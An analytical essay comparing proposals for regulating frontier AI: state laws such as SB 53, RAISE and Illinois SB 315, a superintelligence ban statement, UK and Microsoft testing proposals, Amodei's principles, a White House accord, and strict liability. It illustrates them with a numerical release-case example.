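California's next law, SB 53, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Since January 2026, they have had to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

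None of this requires a model to be safe. A developer that honestly reported a 3% chance of disaster could still release the model if its framework allowed it. Publishing the figure might discourage the release, though, because customers, journalists and insurers could read it.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, and if they wait, society may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce better evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government bodies ways to check what the companies claim. Ziosi and colleagues think California will need to go beyond SB 53, with better ways of evaluating models and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

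This argument rests on the value of information, so it is a form of expected-value reasoning. It resembles the case for waiting to learn more, except that the public is exposed to the model while officials learn. That approach makes sense for harms that start small, but officials might not get evidence of the risk of a $2 trillion cyberattack until the attack happens.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer that violates SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million. In the release case, the developer would earn $5 billion in a year, so a six-month delay would cost it $2.5 billion. If it broke its own framework to avoid the delay, it would risk a fine of up to 0.04% of what it saved. Any further deterrence would have to come from the threat of lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

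New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar structure but gives developers only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

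Illinois passed the third of these laws, SB 315, in 2026. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. The audits will help most where a company breaks its promises, for instance by leaving its filters switched off for months. They will help less if the promises are too weak, since an auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework when nobody had established that those tests could detect a dangerous model.

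| Law | What the developer must show | Standard | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Systemic risks are acceptable | A limit the developer sets | The EU's AI Office | Release, unless the Commission intervenes | Burden of proof, in a mild form |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Care against critical harm | Reasonable care | Auditors, and a court if the state sues | Release, and the state must prove carelessness | Both |
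| California SB 53 | It has a framework and follows it | The developer's own framework | State officials and the public | Release | Expected value of better evidence |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer's own framework | State officials and the public | Release | Expected value of better evidence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with a yearly audit | The developer's own framework | Independent auditors and state officials | Release | Expected value, with more checking |

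All five would let the developer in the release case go ahead on its own estimate of 1%, despite the doubt about that estimate, provided it did the required work and kept to its own limits.

### A ban until scientists and the public agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the ban to remain until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

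Of the proposals in the debate, this one relies most fully on the burden of proof. It includes no estimate of the probability of disaster or of the benefits. No one may build superintelligence until the evidence persuades most of the relevant scientists, so disagreement among experts keeps the ban in place. Under the Rio Declaration, by contrast, governments can't use such disagreement as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't oblige them to impose a ban.

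The requirement for public buy-in goes beyond safety. Even if every scientist agreed that a system was controllable, people might reject it because they feared for their jobs or disliked the idea. Neither precaution nor cost-benefit analysis normally gives the public such a veto. A veto makes some sense for a technology that would change everyone's life, but a government would have to decide whether a referendum, an opinion poll or an ordinary vote in parliament counted as buy-in.

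The harder practical problem is how scientists could reach a consensus about a system that nobody is allowed to build. They could study weaker models, and perhaps prove general results about how to control stronger ones. If Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest once the finished system exists, the ban could make the consensus needed to lift it very hard to reach. Supporters could reply that this is a reason to be patient, since the alternative is to build the system to find out whether it is safe.

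The statement would not settle the release case, because the model there is not a superintelligence. Officials enforcing the ban would still have to collect much of the same evidence to judge how close a training run was to superintelligence.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the British parliament had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

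The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin make a broader precautionary case in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They want governments to regulate both AI as a technology and its particular applications, and to start before anyone is sure how large the dangers are. This resembles the weak version of the precautionary principle, since one could accept it and still leave the burden of proof with the regulator. The argument also depends on how bad the possible harms are, so it seems to rest on expected value as well as precaution.

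### Evidence before release and a power to stop

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has gone further than the British government. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, and several of them match the parts of a burden-of-proof rule. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, so developers have no definite standard to prove they meet. No law requires developers to provide evidence of safety before release or to have their claims independently verified. Nobody has the power to restrict or halt a model if the evidence is bad.

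Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent. The committee praises its work but points out that it is not a regulator. A developer can refuse it access to a new model, or release the model despite its warning. For example, the institute might put the chance of disaster at 8%, and the developer could go ahead as if it were 1%.

The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. If this duty required only reasonable steps, it would work much like SB 1047, but no developer of a general-purpose model could meet a duty to prevent all harm. The committee thinks a government accountable to parliament must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas developers set that limit themselves under the EU's Code.

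Its case rests partly on the burden of proof and partly on expected benefits. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and argues that the country will get this benefit only if people trust the technology. On this view, safety evidence is worth having even for a model that turns out to be harmless.

By a rough calculation for the release case, a month spent gathering evidence would cost about $4.2 billion in lost benefits. If the evidence then led people to use the model 10% more for the remaining eleven months, it would add about $4.6 billion, more than making up the loss. If use rose by only 5%, the gain would not cover the loss, and the month would need to reduce the risk as well. Nobody knows how much official evidence would increase use, and more than a billion people already use AI without it.

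The committee treats open-weight models as a separate problem because no one can recall them once they are released. A power to stop a release does little if the regulator can use it only after people have downloaded the weights, so the evidence for these models has to be provided before release.

### Testing by the government

Microsoft wants compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) recommends three layers of evaluation: by the developer, by qualified outsiders, and by the government for the most serious risks. Scrutiny would increase with the risk. Governments have expertise and secret data, for example about weapons, that companies lack.

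A law can require testing without reversing the burden of proof. It could oblige a developer to hand over its model but allow release unless the testers found something wrong. A law that reversed the burden could require the same tests but would block release until the testers were satisfied. The developer in the release case, whose tests are inconclusive, could release its model under the first law but not under the second.

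Microsoft prefers graduated responses. Legislation would authorize officials in advance to demand more information or testing, then to impose safeguards and conditions on release, and if necessary to restrict access to computing power. Microsoft also wants graduated limits on AI that conducts AI research by itself. Graduated responses suit inconclusive evidence better than a choice between approval and refusal, because an official with some doubts can ask for something short of a ban. They also give the official more discretion, and a developer may not know until late in the process what will satisfy the official.

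The proposal combines both approaches. The compulsory test puts part of the burden of producing evidence on the developer, while matching restrictions to risk is closer to weighing costs and benefits. The company also has a commercial interest in the proposal. The testing duty would fall first on the developers with the strongest models, which in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government write the safety limits as well. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, and publish them within six months. This system is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners and nuclear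 inspectors do, and developers that hid known risks would face penalties.

A hazard scale would stop companies from judging their own models against their own thresholds. But it needs a reliable way to assign a model to a level, and METR's reviewers could not do that with certainty even for Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The government would therefore need a rule for models that might belong to either of two levels. The developer would bear the burden of proof if the government chose the higher level, as Anthropic did for itself in May 2025, and the examiner would bear it if the government chose the lower one.

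### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. *Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, and Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with some. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn.

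A reviewer who reads a finished safety report sees only the evidence the developer chose to include, a problem that better paperwork cannot solve. An evaluator embedded in the company could also see which tests it dropped and which warnings it overruled. But if the evaluator finds that the 1% figure in the release case should be 5%, that changes nothing unless a regulator can act on the finding or the company agrees to.

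Unlike a duty to produce evidence about a particular model, the speed limits would apply to a developer even if its latest model passed every test. They are precautionary because they restrict everyone before anyone has shown that a given step is dangerous. They resemble the cap on scaling that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend for a regulator who does not know what the developer will learn.

Amodei defends the package by comparing risks and benefits, so his position rests on both approaches. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He therefore thinks the question is how to build it as well as whether to. This is a fair criticism of any analysis that treats the 1% in the release case as a fixed property of the model. Better safeguards would lower the probability, and a regulator who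 considers only release and refusal will miss the options that change it. The criticism also gives reason to doubt confident promises of safety, because one careful company cannot make the risk small by itself if the risk depends on many people's choices.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Legislation in Congress has largely stalled. That may change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both chambers, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and may oppose their bills. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a bill.

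### The White House accord

For now, the federal government relies on promises from AI companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, covers ordinary models too, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the standards are voluntary.

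The companies agreed on dates in December. By the end of 2026, each is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

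*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies are due to hire auditors at least a year before Illinois requires an audit, and they can change their standards without waiting for a legislature. If the standards prove useless, dropping them is also easier than repealing a law.

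But the accord gives nobody outside the companies the power to stop a release. A developer chooses its auditor, pays it, and decides what to do about its findings. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model is released unless the developer decides otherwise, so the burden of proof stays with whoever wants to hold it back. A company that keeps its promises may also be at a competitive disadvantage to one that doesn't. A supporter could defend the accord on expected-value grounds by arguing that requiring official approval would cost more than the harm it prevented. That argument would need an estimate of the harm, which is what the critics dispute.

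| Proposal or commitment | What the developer must show | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development will be safe and controllable | Scientists and the public | The ban continues | Burden of proof |
| House of Commons committee | Evidence of safety before release | Independent verifiers and the government | The government could restrict or halt the model | Both |
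| Compulsory government testing | Results from company, outside and government tests | The government | More tests or safeguards, then tighter limits | Both |
| Government hazard levels | Safeguards that match the model's level | Examiners inside the company | Depends on how officials classify doubtful models | Mainly burden of proof |
| Five principles for legislation | Risk assessments and access for evaluators | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Speed limits apply in any case | Both |
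| White House accord | Internal controls | An auditor the company hires, and its board | The developer decides | Expected value, if anything |

### Strict liability

People who dislike both approval and voluntary promises often favour liability, as David Sacks does. A victim suing under ordinary negligence law has to prove that the developer was careless. *Strict liability* makes the developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The victim then doesn't have to argue about which tests a reasonable company would have run, but still has to prove that the model caused the damage.

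Causation can be difficult to prove. After a cyberattack, the victim might have to show which model the attackers used and that they could not have carried out the attack with another. A new EU directive on product liability, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes this somewhat easier for individuals. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that it caused the damage, a court can presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely. The company then has to disprove it, so the burden of proof can shift after a release as well as before one.

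Strict liability rests on expected value, but it leaves the developer, rather than a regulator, to estimate the chance of disaster. The developer has better information, and it releases the model if its expected profit exceeds its expected liability payments.

This doesn't work if the company cannot pay. In the release case, the developer could pay at most $200 billion of the $2 trillion, leaving $1.8 trillion unpaid. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected shortfall is $18 billion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

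Suppose the model also had a 10% chance of causing a $10 billion accident of the same kind. A court could add $180 billion to the damages for that accident. This would add $18 billion (10% of $180 billion) to the developer's expected payments, making them equal to the total expected harm. The developer could afford the full $190 billion in damages.

The remedy works only if smaller accidents with the same causes tend to come before the large one. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Nobody could agree on that probability before the release, and a jury is unlikely to estimate it better than METR.

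Liability can also be too strict. In the release case, a developer that pays for all the harm from a disaster still collects only a tenth of the benefit. If it could pay the full $2 trillion, releasing now would be worth 5 − 2,000*p* billion dollars to it, and waiting for safeguards would be worth 2.5 − 400*p* billion. It would wait if *p* were above about 0.16% and abandon the release if *p* were above about 0.63%. Both thresholds are a tenth of those for society as a whole. At its own estimate of 1%, the developer would keep the model off the market, although releasing it immediately would be worth an expected $30 billion to society.
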